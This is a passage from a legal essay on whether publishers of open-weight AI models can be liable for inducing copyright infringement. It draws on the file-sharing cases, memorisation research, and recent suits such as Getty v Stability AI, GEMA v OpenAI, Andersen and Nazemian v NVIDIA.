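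He then went through StreamCast's emails, which were damning. Before it licensed the technology behind Morpheus, its chairman had tested it by searching for songs by the country singer Garth Brooks. He later complained that a rival program found 2,700 of them and Morpheus only 60. The art director circulated a picture of the program showing a search for Sting recordings. About five hours later she sent another version with the artist information blurred, which she described as "keeping the examples but covering our asses". When a user complained that there was too little Elvis and Muddy Waters on the network, StreamCast replied that it didn't control what people shared, and added, "Maybe you should load some up."

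StreamCast argued that filtering copyrighted files didn't work well and would block lawful ones. Wilson accepted that a jury might agree, but thought the technical dispute irrelevant because the executives had not wanted a filter even if it worked. The former chief technology officer testified that he had proposed one, and that the chief executive liked it only for matching advertisements to users' searches. When the music-identification company Gracenote offered its technology in 2002, the employee handling the offer asked a colleague how to word the refusal, writing, "I know this is something we DO NOT want to do".

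Wilson also rejected the company's defences. Its terms of service forbade infringement, but its conduct contradicted them. Its executives said they had planned to pay for licensed music one day, but Wilson considered the business as it existed. StreamCast also claimed that it hadn't known of the plaintiffs' copyrights until they sued. Wilson replied that everyone knows most popular music and films are copyrighted. The publisher of an image model could hardly claim not to know that a film studio's most famous characters are copyrighted, though it might claim this about the work of an obscure illustrator.

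Wilson went too far when he wrote that StreamCast "must at least make a good faith attempt to mitigate" the infringement. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in its *Initial Analysis of the Grokster Remand Opinion* that this could be read as a duty to redesign products, which would contradict footnote 12. CDT is right, and *Cox* has since made such a duty even harder to defend.

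CDT also argued that internal emails should only corroborate outward statements or actions, and that a plaintiff should have some evidence of those before it can demand a company's files. Otherwise, it warned, copyright owners could go on "fishing expeditions" through the correspondence of any technology company they disliked. This standard is somewhat stricter than Souter's, which allows proof other than a public message. But his rule does require expression or affirmative steps, and a private wish that people would infringe is neither. A studio also can't read a publisher's emails before it sues, so it will usually need something public to get past a motion to dismiss.

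### LimeWire and isoHunt

LimeWire worked much like Morpheus, and Wood ruled against its makers in May 2010. She replaced that opinion in April 2011 with an amended one, *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2011), which also held the company's chairman, Mark Gorton, liable for inducement. A study of 1,800 files found that 93% were copyrighted or very likely to be, and estimated that the same was true of 98.8% of the files people requested.

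Wood inferred intent because LimeWire knew about the infringement, tried to attract infringing users and help them infringe, depended on them for income, and did little to stop them. The company had asked users to confirm that they would not infringe, and in 2006 it had added an optional filter that could recognise copyrighted files, but she considered neither a serious barrier.

Her rulings on evidence are useful for anyone suing over a model release. She admitted emails and forum posts by LimeWire's employees, talking points from its public relations firm, and Google's records of the search terms LimeWire had bought for an advertising campaign. She excluded what one employee wrote after leaving the company. She also admitted evidence of conduct too old for the record companies to sue over, because it could reveal the motive for what LimeWire did later. By the same logic, a plaintiff could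 use a publisher's launch post as evidence against it years later.

isoHunt produced the first appellate decision to affirm liability under the inducement standard, according to Platzer and Lundy (2013). The site collected torrent files, small files that tell a downloading program where to find the pieces of a larger one. For a time it displayed the 20 highest-grossing films in American cinemas, and anyone who clicked on a title received an invitation to upload a torrent for it. Fung posted requests for torrents of particular films and helped users burn pirated ones onto DVDs. The Ninth Circuit treated his encouragement of uploads as the most important evidence. His advertising income and lack of a copyright filter only supported it. He had removed pornography and fake files from his sites, which showed that he could filter when he wanted to.

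The court also did not rely on statements by the forum's moderators, because Fung disputed that he controlled them and his own words were enough. It gave no weight to the way his sites sorted files into browsable categories, which in its view sent no inducing message. By the same reasoning, sorting fine-tuned models into "portraits", "landscapes" and "cartoons" should not count as evidence of inducement.

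### Causation

Fung and Google, which filed a brief in the case, argued that a defendant should be liable only for infringements that its inducing messages had caused, which would have required the studios to link Fung's posts to people who infringed because of them. The Ninth Circuit instead held that a company that offers a service intending people to infringe with it, and shows that intent, is liable for the infringement that occurs through the service. The court relied on a footnote in *Grokster* under which the culpable act includes distributing the tool as well as encouraging its misuse.

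Techdirt's *IsoHunt Still Guilty Of Contributory Infringement* complains that this makes the causation element redundant, because a plaintiff who has proved distribution and infringement has already proved causation. That is nearly true when only one company supplies the product. But the Ninth Circuit noted that other sites offered the same service as Fung's, so the studios could not assume that a given infringement involved his. It left the trial court to determine, when calculating damages, how much infringement he had caused.

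This would help the studio in the T-shirt example. If the publisher of the base image model had released it to promote infringement, the studio wouldn't need to show that the hobbyist or the shopkeeper had read the launch post. It would still need to show that the picture came from that publisher's model and not from one of its many competitors. That is easy if the hobbyist names the base model on the download page, but much harder if the hobbyist has merged several publishers' models. Fung's users were using his own websites and trackers, so a court might hesitate to apply such a loose test to a model that a stranger has altered.

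The Ninth Circuit saw that its approach could create enormous liability and set some limits. The intent must be the company's own, so a plaintiff cannot rely on "stray or unauthorized statements" that agency law would not attribute to the company. A company that later develops a bad purpose is not liable for infringement that happened before then. And a company can rehabilitate itself by actively discouraging infringement, because a bad purpose is "not a virus that infects all future actions."

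These limits on timing are harder to apply to weights than to a website. Suppose a publisher releases a model innocently in January and starts advertising it for piracy in June. It should not be liable for infringements in March. But someone who downloaded the model in January might first infringe with it in July, and *Fung* does not settle whether the publisher is liable for that. If the publisher instead advertises the model for piracy in January and stops promoting piracy in June, the January copies will still be in circulation, whereas Fung could change his website for everyone at once. If distributing the tool is part of the culpable act, stopping probably protects the publisher better from liability for new releases and later downloads than for copies people already have.

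### The same evidence in a model release

Most of the evidence in these cases has a counterpart in the release of an open-weight model:

| In the file-sharing cases | In an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| StreamCast's advertisements to Napster's users, and Grokster's newsletter | Launch posts, press releases and social-media posts by staff |
| StreamCast's presentations describing what its network offered | The model card, a document describing a model's abilities, tests and limits |
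| The picture of a search for Sting, and isoHunt's list of box-office hits | Demonstrations, sample images and suggested prompts |
| Test searches for Garth Brooks | The choice of benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models |
| Emails about capturing Napster's users | Internal messages about who will want the model, and why |
| Help with playing and copying pirated films | Replies to support requests and forum questions |
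| Advertising income that grew with use | Income from paid hosting, consulting or investors impressed by download numbers |

A launch post is the most natural place to find an inducing message. A claim that a model can draw "anything you can imagine" is very weak evidence of a purpose to promote infringement. An invitation to make new episodes of a named cartoon series now that hosted services have blocked it would be stronger evidence. The publisher would be appealing to people who can no longer do this elsewhere, much as StreamCast appealed to people who were about to lose Napster. The word "uncensored" is harder to judge because it may refer to politics, sex or medical questions rather than copyright.

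Demonstrations can be as strong evidence of purpose as slogans. Souter cited patent cases in which sales staff had induced infringement by demonstrating an infringing use to customers. A publisher's gallery full of famous film characters would be similar, unless the publisher had a licence or a good fair-use argument for the pictures. One such picture among hundreds would be much weaker evidence. If staff had removed the characters' names from the sample prompts but kept the pictures, a judge might well compare this to StreamCast's blurred screenshot.

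Wilson reasoned that StreamCast would not have tested Morpheus by its infringing capabilities unless it intended people to infringe. That inference is harder to draw for AI, because a publisher may test whether a model reproduces song lyrics in order to stop it from doing so. The test is the same whether the publisher regards a high score as a fault or a selling point, so the useful evidence is whether the staff then tried to lower the score, ignored it, or put it in the announcement.

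A model card's warning that people may misuse the model proves only that the publisher expected misuse. The same is true of safety tests like OpenAI's. A card would be much more damaging to the publisher if it recommended settings for imitating a named singer's recordings.

Internal messages matter most when they explain an ambiguous public act. If a publisher advertises its model as good at "familiar characters", an internal email in which an employee writes that everyone will know which studio this means could settle whether the publisher intended to promote infringement. Without any public encouragement, the same email is weaker evidence. A chief executive's launch plan is almost certainly attributable to the company, but a junior engineer's joke may not be.

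Whether a support reply is evidence of unlawful purpose depends on what the staff member was helping with. Explaining how to load the weights or fix a memory error is ordinary technical support, even though some of the people who benefit will infringe. Telling a user how to make the model copy a particular character more accurately is close to what StreamCast did when it helped people watch pirated copies of *Shrek*. If the advice comes from a volunteer moderator, the plaintiff will first have to show that the moderator spoke for the publisher.

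Income is likely to be the weakest evidence against the publisher of a general-purpose model. Souter's inference relied on two facts: StreamCast and Grokster earned more as people used their software more, and most of that use was infringing. A publisher's hosting business may also grow with the popularity of its free model, but the second fact is missing if people mainly use the model to write code and summarise documents. The inference would be stronger for a model that people download almost entirely to clone famous singers' recordings, though even then income could only support other evidence.

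### Careless speech and careful lawyers

Critics often complain that this test punishes companies for careless speech and rewards those with careful lawyers. StreamCast's staff put nearly all the evidence the studios could have wanted in writing. A rival with the same software, users and income might have escaped liability if its staff had discussed their plans only in conversation. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented StreamCast until the Supreme Court's decision, had predicted that the inducement theory would have a chilling effect on innovators, and it thought Wilson's ruling confirmed this. An honest company might also fear that a court will misread an enthusiastic email years later.

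Chander and Sunder (2005), in *Grokster Benefits Information Technology Companies*, took the opposite view two days after the Supreme Court ruled, writing that the decision substantially reduced technology companies' risks. There is a good case for this, because a company can control what it promotes. The film companies had wanted liability to depend on how much people used a product to infringe, which a company can neither control nor reliably predict. Advertising a product for piracy also does harm of its own by attracting people who want to infringe, so it is reasonable to treat companies that do this differently from those that don't.

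Conduct can also prove purpose under the test. StreamCast blocked the people who were monitoring its network and built its service around Napster's users, and a lawyer could not have removed that evidence by editing the company's statements. Attempts to look innocent can also backfire, as the blurred screenshot did.

The complaint has more force against open-weight models than it had against file-sharing. A publisher hardly needs to advertise that a good image model can copy characters, since users will discover this themselves and publish instructions. A publisher that quietly hopes for this but does nothing to encourage it will probably avoid liability for inducement. Courts could hold it liable only by inferring purpose from the model's abilities and popularity, which *Sony* forbids when the model has substantial lawful uses. Justice Holmes warned in 1911 that "nice questions", meaning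 finely balanced ones, would arise about when the seller of an ordinary article becomes an accomplice. Post, Bridy and Sandefur open their essay on *Grokster*, *"Nice Questions" Unanswered*, with this remark.

The worst result would be for publishers to tell their engineers to stop writing about misuse, and the case law gives them little reason to do so. If an engineer warns before release that people will use the model to copy a studio's characters, the warning is evidence that the publisher knew about the misuse, but knowledge alone is not enough for inducement. If the publisher acts on the warning, it has evidence of a lawful purpose. StreamCast's emails hurt its case because they showed that its executives wanted infringing users and planned to attract more.

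## The user's own violation, and whether the weights are themselves copies

A reckless launch post doesn't make a publisher liable if nobody then infringes with the model, so the studio in the T-shirt example has to prove the shopkeeper's infringement as well as the publisher's purpose. Infringement was easy to prove in the file-sharing cases because a user who downloaded a song got an exact copy, and Grokster and StreamCast conceded that most downloads were infringing. A model, however, produces a new output each time someone runs it, often on a computer that neither the publisher nor the studio can see.

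Some copyright owners argue that the weights contain copies of the works in the training data, so the publisher infringes directly by posting the weights. On this theory, the owners don't need to prove anything about users. The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* plead both this theory and inducement.

### What the user must have done

The user must have copied protected expression. American courts ask whether the output is substantially similar to the protected parts of an earlier work, and a general style is not protected. A picture in the style of a studio's films is probably lawful, but a recognisable picture of the studio's best-known character may well infringe. *AI and copyright*, from the law firm Clifford Chance, rates fictional characters as the riskiest outputs. The character is arguably a protected work in itself, so its owner may not have to trace the picture to a specific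 image in the training data.

Copying is harder for a photographer to prove. Suppose someone asks a model for a lighthouse at sunset and the result resembles a particular photograph. The model may have learned from that photograph or from thousands of others of the same lighthouse, and most developers keep the exact contents of their training data secret.

Users can infringe copyright unintentionally, and they can do so at home. The Copyright Act limits the performance and display rights to public performances and displays, but the reproduction right covers private copies too.

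Private copying may still be fair use, as time-shifting was in *Sony*. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market. A father who prints a cartoon character on a birthday card has a better defence than a shopkeeper who sells T-shirts of it, because studios earn money by licensing T-shirts. In *Grokster* such differences hardly mattered, since most users were getting complete songs and films without paying. With a model, whether the use is fair can change from one picture to the next. That variation doesn't always help the publisher, because the defendant usually has to prove fair use, and a publisher that knows nothing about its users will struggle to explain why they made their pictures.

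The infringement must also take place in the United States. In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that a company does not break US copyright law by authorising acts that happen entirely abroad, even if it authorises them from within the United States. If a Californian publisher encourages a user in Brazil to copy a studio's character, and the picture never leaves Brazil, the studio would have to sue under Brazilian law. It could use US law if the user shipped T-shirts bearing the picture to American customers.

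### Proving what happened on a private computer

A studio has no server logs to ask for, and it can't survey private computers as the statistician in *Grokster* surveyed the network. It can start by prompting the model itself to show what the model can do, but this doesn't prove that any user has done it, and the studio can't infringe its own copyright. It needs evidence of what real users have made, and the easiest users to find are those who publish their work. People sell T-shirts, post videos and upload pictures to online galleries, sometimes with the prompt and the name of the model. Some image programs save both in the picture file. Once the studio has identified a user, it can ask a court to order them to hand over records or testify. The studio has to show only that infringement is more likely than not.

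The lack of logs matters less for users who sell infringing goods, because they have to show them to customers, and a studio can find them that way. The users a studio can't find are mostly making pictures for themselves, and they are the most likely to have a good fair-use defence. The studio's main difficulty is proving scale. One T-shirt may be enough to prove that one user infringed the copyright in one character, but it can't show that most people use the model to infringe. Souter treated advertising income as evidence of purpose partly because most use of the software in Grokster was infringing.

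In England, the photo agency Getty Images dropped a claim over the outputs of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, shortly before closing submissions. According to the judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty had put examples of allegedly infringing pictures in evidence. By the time it dropped the claim, Stability had blocked the prompts said to have produced them, and Getty had largely obtained what it wanted from the claim. A publisher can't end a dispute this way once people have downloaded the model.

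### The argument that the weights are copies

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device." A DVD qualifies even though people need a player to watch the film on it. The argument is that if a computer can reproduce a novel from a file of weights, the file contains a copy of the novel, and a company that posts the file is distributing the novel.

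*Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* would not protect the publisher from a claim that the weights are themselves infringing copies, because all three cases concern liability for what other people do. Direct infringement doesn't require a bad purpose, and the copyright owner wouldn't have to identify any infringing user. The publisher also couldn't escape liability by showing that the model has many lawful uses, just as a disc with a pirated film on it doesn't become lawful because it also contains a spreadsheet program. The publisher's main defence would be fair use.

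AI companies usually reply that weights contain only statistical correlations, not anybody's expression. This is true of most of what a model learns, but training sometimes stores particular passages or pictures in the weights in a form the model can reproduce. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call getting the material back out extraction. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in earlier work that extracted text must have been in the weights because a model "is not a magical portal" to somewhere else. That seems right, at least for long and distinctive passages. Researchers have to measure how much a model has memorised, and from which works.

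### Measuring memorisation in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through BitTorrent and several developers used for training. The researchers picked 100 of the test books at random. The other 100 included works linked to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta, along with popular and obscure titles.

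The researchers measured how likely a model was to continue a passage word for word. They took 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book, used the first 50 as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. Then they moved ten characters forward and did it again, until they reached the end of the book. For *The Great Gatsby*, this produced about 27,000 overlapping passages.

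The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, each calculated from the text before it. This product is tiny unless every token is nearly certain. If each correct token had a 90% chance, the model would produce the full continuation about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). The researchers counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%.

Because this threshold may seem low, the researchers checked it on text that the models could not have memorised. They tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training cutoff. In one of these, a novel, the most likely continuation had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one book in the collection, it reproduced only widely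 copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible. These checks are convincing and suggest that the study, if anything, undercounts memorisation.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. The table gives the share of two books that the researchers could extract at three levels of probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

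| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

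For more than two-fifths of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B would continue the text word for word at least half the time. The researchers then extracted a nearly perfect copy of the whole book, starting from only the first few words of its first chapter.

The average across Books3 obscures this result. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages overall, which a defendant could cite to show that memorisation is rare. But copyright protects particular works, so J. K. Rowling's lawyers would care about the result for one book, though Kadrey's lawyers could do little with the same study.

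The researchers chose half of the sample deliberately, so the results don't give a memorisation rate for all of Books3. They also tested models that continue a text, not chatbots trained to answer questions. For most books, extraction requires the user to type in 50 tokens of the original for every 50 they get back, so it is a poor way to pirate a novel. A later study by some of the same researchers is a little less reassuring, because it found that passages near the 0.1% threshold often come out almost word for word on the first try if the model is set to give the same answer every time.

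Few people would read *Harry Potter* this way. That matters a great deal to an inducement claim, because the copyright owner needs users who infringed, but it hardly affects the claim that the weights are copies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a copy inside a model might count even if there were no practical way to get it out. That goes too far, since the statutory definition requires that people can perceive or reproduce the work from the object. This requirement doesn't weaken the case over a book that researchers have extracted.

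### The English answer: *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty also dropped its claim over training, because it had no evidence that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. That left a claim for what English law calls secondary infringement, which differs from secondary liability in the United States. A company commits secondary infringement by importing, selling or distributing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the weights were such an article.

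On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim, but she agreed with Getty that an electronic copy in intangible storage could be an article. Stability had argued that only a physical object could be one. She reasoned that authors would otherwise lose protection whenever people dealt in copies electronically.

Getty lost because it accepted that the weights contained no copies of its photographs. It argued that this didn't matter, since Stability had made copies to train the model, and doing so in the UK would have been infringement. It relied on a 2004 case in which the judge treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held a Sony game. In Getty's case, Smith reasoned that the chip had held the game, if only briefly, whereas the weights had never held the photographs. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, she called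 the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training.

One expert pointed out that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion took up about 220 terabytes, while the early versions' weights fitted into a 3.44-gigabyte file. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller, so they can't store all the pictures, though they could store some. The experts on both sides agreed that the model can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data, but Getty had no evidence that this had happened with any photograph it was suing over.

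In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, calling the point novel and important. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal hearing is scheduled for November 2026.

The appeal matters more to publishers of open weights than to companies that host their models. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Smith treated downloading weights in the UK as importation, and thought Stability would have had the necessary knowledge if the model had been an infringing copy. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that no weights enter the country when British customers use a model on a foreign server. If Getty wins, a developer could lawfully offer the same model as a hosted service from abroad but not as a download.

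### The German answer: *GEMA v. OpenAI*

On 11 November 2025, a week after the English judgment, the Regional Court Munich I reached the opposite result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which represents songwriters and music publishers, sued over nine song lyrics. The court found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that memorising them was reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

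According to Clifford Chance, the court compared the model to lossy compression, which shrinks a music file by discarding some of its detail. The model could reconstruct the lyrics almost word for word, although it did not store them as an ordinary text file. The court also distinguished the model from the ChatGPT service built on top of it, whose filters can block an output without removing anything from the weights. That distinction does not help publishers of open weights, who release the model without the service. The judgment is less clear about which acts create which liability, and it does not address where OpenAI trained the models.

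OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026), and in August 2026 the case was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six musical works, in a decision that also isn't final. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters in its model and to stop offering the model in Germany.

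The English and German courts disagree less than their results suggest. Smith accepted that an electronic copy could be an infringing copy, but decided the case on the agreed fact that Getty's pictures weren't in the weights. The Munich court found as a fact that the lyrics at issue were in the weights. An English claimant who could extract a whole novel from a model might succeed even on Smith's reasoning.

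### What is left for *Grokster*

American courts have not settled whether a model's weights are themselves copies of the works it was trained on. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models held compressed copies of the books they had trained on. Clifford Chance explains that this assumption made little difference because filters stood between the models and the public, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. A publisher of open weights could not make the same argument, since it gives the public the model itself. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert could not get any model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books, which fits the figures for *Sandman Slim*.

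Both judges found the training to be fair use, although Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's use of pirated copies. Neither ruling settles whether a company may distribute a model from which anyone can extract a whole book. Cooper and colleagues expect the fair-use analysis to differ when a developer shares a model instead of keeping it in-house. The model publisher's argument looks weaker when the model is shared, because an extractable novel can substitute for the original as general knowledge of English prose cannot.

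If American courts accept that weights can be copies, owners of heavily memorised works will have little need for *Grokster* against the publisher. They would have to overcome the fair-use defence, but would not have to prove the publisher's intent or what any user did. Inducement would also be easier to prove against other people, because downloading the weights would itself reproduce the work, and a hosting site can count downloads. Someone who ran a website urging people to download a model for the novels inside it would be in much the same position as Gary Fung, who was held liable for inducing infringement through his BitTorrent sites.

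Even if courts accept that the weights are copies, most owners would still need *Grokster*. Kadrey could hardly base a claim on less than 0.4% of a novel. The studio in the T-shirt example would have to show that the publisher's base model contained its character, though the likeness may have come from the stills the hobbyist added. If courts reject the theory, any owner suing over what users do will need evidence of the publisher's purpose. Claims about the original training will continue separately.

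The copy theory would also give publishers a reason to take care before release, which the inducement rule mostly does not. The experts in *Getty* named duplicates in the training data as the presumed main cause of memorisation. A publisher can remove duplicates and test whether the model reproduces well-known books. If the weights are copies, a publisher that skipped these steps could be liable for memorised books it did not check for.

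## How courts have treated inducement claims against AI developers

Most American copyright suits against AI developers claim that the company copied the owner's works while training a model, so what users later do with the model hardly matters. Companies that give away their weights face such suits too. According to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, the car-photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures. A win for Evox wouldn't make anyone liable for the pictures users generate.

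An inducement claim requires that someone else infringed. In the cases against AI developers, the alleged infringers have included people who downloaded an image model, customers who could use a company's scripts to fetch pirated books, users of a video service, and a developer's own employees. A ruling about one group may be of little use in a case about another. For example, a script that downloads a particular set of books has far fewer lawful uses than a model that can draw almost anything.

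These cases are also at an early stage, and most of the rulings decide motions to dismiss. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. A plaintiff who defeats the motion has not proved that anyone infringed or that the company wanted them to, and other trial judges are free to disagree with the ruling. But defeating the motion is valuable because it usually leads to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. In the file-sharing cases, internal emails were some of the best evidence of purpose.

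### *Andersen v. Stability AI*: releasing the weights

Anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion, the image model at issue in the English *Getty* case. Sarah Andersen and nine other artists are suing four companies over the model. They say Stability and Runway trained and distributed versions of it, and Midjourney and DeviantArt built it into their own products. The artists allege that the developers trained the model using LAION, a dataset of links to about five billion images, including their work.

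In October 2023, Judge Orrick dismissed nearly all of the artists' claims except the training claim against Stability. He told the artists to clarify their allegation that the model contained "compressed copies" of their pictures. Their amended complaint did so, and added claims that Stability had induced infringement by giving away Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL 1.0, and that Runway had done so by giving away version 1.5. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) allowed both inducement claims to proceed in August 2024.

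Under one of the artists' two theories, people who download or use the model infringe because it contains copies of the artists' pictures, and Stability induces that infringement by offering the download. Stability objected that this was just a claim for distributing copies, relabeled as inducement. Orrick thought the answer depended on how the model works and how other people run it, so he left the overlap between the two claims for summary judgment, when he will have evidence about both.

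The artists' other theory was that users generate infringing pictures and that Stability encouraged them to. They relied on a remark by Stability's chief executive that the company had shrunk a collection of 100,000 gigabytes into a two-gigabyte file able to "recreate any of those" images. They also cited academic research in which the model had reproduced some of its training images. Stability replied that an isolated remark could not prove a purpose to promote infringement, especially since the artists did not dispute that the model had substantial lawful uses.

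Orrick distinguished the case from *Sony*, where the plaintiffs had no evidence of intent even after discovery. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built to a significant extent on copyrighted works and necessarily invokes copies or protected elements of them when it runs. Orrick found it plausible that the model "was created to facilitate that infringement by design." Stability says any near-copies are a glitch, and Orrick also left that dispute for later.

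The compression remark is better evidence of what the company thought the file contained than of what it wanted users to do. It supports the theory that the weights are copies, but it is much weaker evidence of inducement than StreamCast's advertisements to Napster's users, because it contains no invitation to recreate a particular picture. A jury might also take it as a boast about clever engineering, since a two-gigabyte file is far too small to hold all the training images.

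Orrick's inference about design is also open to question. Under *Sony*, courts may not infer intent merely from the design of a product with substantial lawful uses, and Orrick quoted *Grokster*'s account of that rule. He avoided it by accepting, for now, that the model cannot run without drawing on protected works. The evidence may not support that assumption. DeviantArt pointed to a study by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which the artists themselves had cited. By DeviantArt's account, the researchers tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and got only 109 near-copies, or about 0.03%. Orrick refused to weigh the study on a motion to dismiss, but it will be harder to avoid at summary judgment.

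### The claim against Runway

Runway argued that the artists had identified no infringement by users of its products and had quoted promotional statements only from Stability. Orrick let the claim proceed anyway. He relied on allegations that Runway had helped train the model (and so knew it used the training images), had offered it on popular coding websites, and had sold products that included it.

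On that reasoning, almost any publisher of open weights could face an inducement claim, because publishers generally know how they trained their models and post them on a coding or model-sharing site. The ruling makes more sense if downloading the weights is itself infringement, because a company that invites people to download them is then inviting them to infringe. If the infringement is instead in the pictures that people make later, the ruling in effect makes a company liable for distributing a product while knowing what it can do. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of liability 19 months later in *Cox*.

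*Cox* may have weakened the download theory less. If every copy of the weights contains the artists' pictures, nobody can use the model at home without first copying them. The artists could then argue that the model is tailored to infringement, even if the pictures it produces do not infringe. Runway's best answer would probably be that most people who download the model are making fair use of whatever it contains. But the artists would first have to prove that the weights contain their own pictures, and a finding that they contain other people's pictures would not be enough.

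Some of the most explicit promotional material in *Andersen* came from Midjourney, which the artists did not accuse of inducement. Its chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists and promoted it as a guide to the styles the product could produce. The company's online showcase also included pictures that users had made using some of the plaintiffs' names. The artists based trademark claims on this material, and those claims survived. If the publisher of an open-weight model circulated such a list, it would be more useful evidence of purpose than the compression remark, because users could learn from it what to ask for. The list's weakness as evidence is that copyright doesn't protect an artist's general style.

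The artists will have to wait for a ruling on the evidence. *Sarah Andersen’s copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026), a post on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, largely at Andersen's request.

### *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*: scripts that fetched pirated books

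The chipmaker NVIDIA also supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for companies building their own language models. The authors Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan say that it came with scripts to download and prepare The Pile, a large collection of training text. They allege that The Pile contained a dataset of about 196,640 books taken from a pirate library, including theirs. They are also suing NVIDIA for using the books to train its own models, but the contributory claim is about its customers.

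In a brief filed nine days after the *Cox* decision, NVIDIA (2026) compared its toolkit to Cox's internet service. It said customers could use the toolkit to train models on licensed text, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. Downloading The Pile was an optional setting, it argued, and did nothing until the customer modified the script. NVIDIA added that it had never promoted the toolkit as a way to infringe, and that the plaintiffs hadn't identified a single customer who had used it to download The Pile. It warned that the plaintiffs' theory could make the makers of cloud platforms and compilers (programs that turn code into a form a computer can run) liable for whatever their customers did.

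On 5 May 2026, Judge Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory infringement claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, he accepted both routes to liability that *Cox* left open. The plaintiffs had alleged that the scripts served no purpose except to speed up infringement, so the scripts could be tailored to infringement even though the toolkit as a whole was not. They had also alleged that NVIDIA induced infringement by writing and distributing code for downloading and extracting copyrighted files. NVIDIA would have known what its customers would get, since it had allegedly trained several of its own models on The Pile.

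NVIDIA argued that inducement requires a company to promote or market its product as a tool for infringement. Judge Tigar held that advertising is only one example of an inducing act. That is a sound reading of *Grokster*, which doesn't limit proof of inducement to public messages. A company that hands out step-by-step instructions for obtaining pirated books has encouraged people to obtain them, even if it doesn't advertise.

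It is less obvious that code counts as instructions. If distributing a tool always counted as encouraging its use, inducement would add very little to the rule on products tailored to infringement, and *Sony* would protect hardly anyone. NVIDIA's scripts are an easier case than most because, as the authors describe them, someone at the company chose this dataset and wrote code to fetch it. A general program for downloading from any web address would not show a similar choice.

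### The whole product or one component

The Supreme Court considered the Betamax as a whole in *Sony* and internet access as a whole in *Cox*. Neither case involved a separate part that was useful only for infringement. The plaintiffs in *Nazemian* allege that the scripts are such a part, and Tigar's decision to consider them separately may matter more to AI companies than anything else in the ruling.

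Courts have good reason to look at a product's components, because otherwise a company could protect a piracy tool by bundling it with a word processor. But if plaintiffs could divide a product however they liked, they could probably find a part of almost any product that looks bad in isolation. NVIDIA's warning about compilers is exaggerated, but the concern behind it is reasonable.

A sensible limit would be to judge a component separately only if it does a distinct job and the rest of the product would still be useful without it. Based on NVIDIA's own argument, the scripts seem to meet this test. NVIDIA stressed that the toolkit works with any dataset, including the customer's own, so the toolkit would still have been useful without any code for fetching The Pile.

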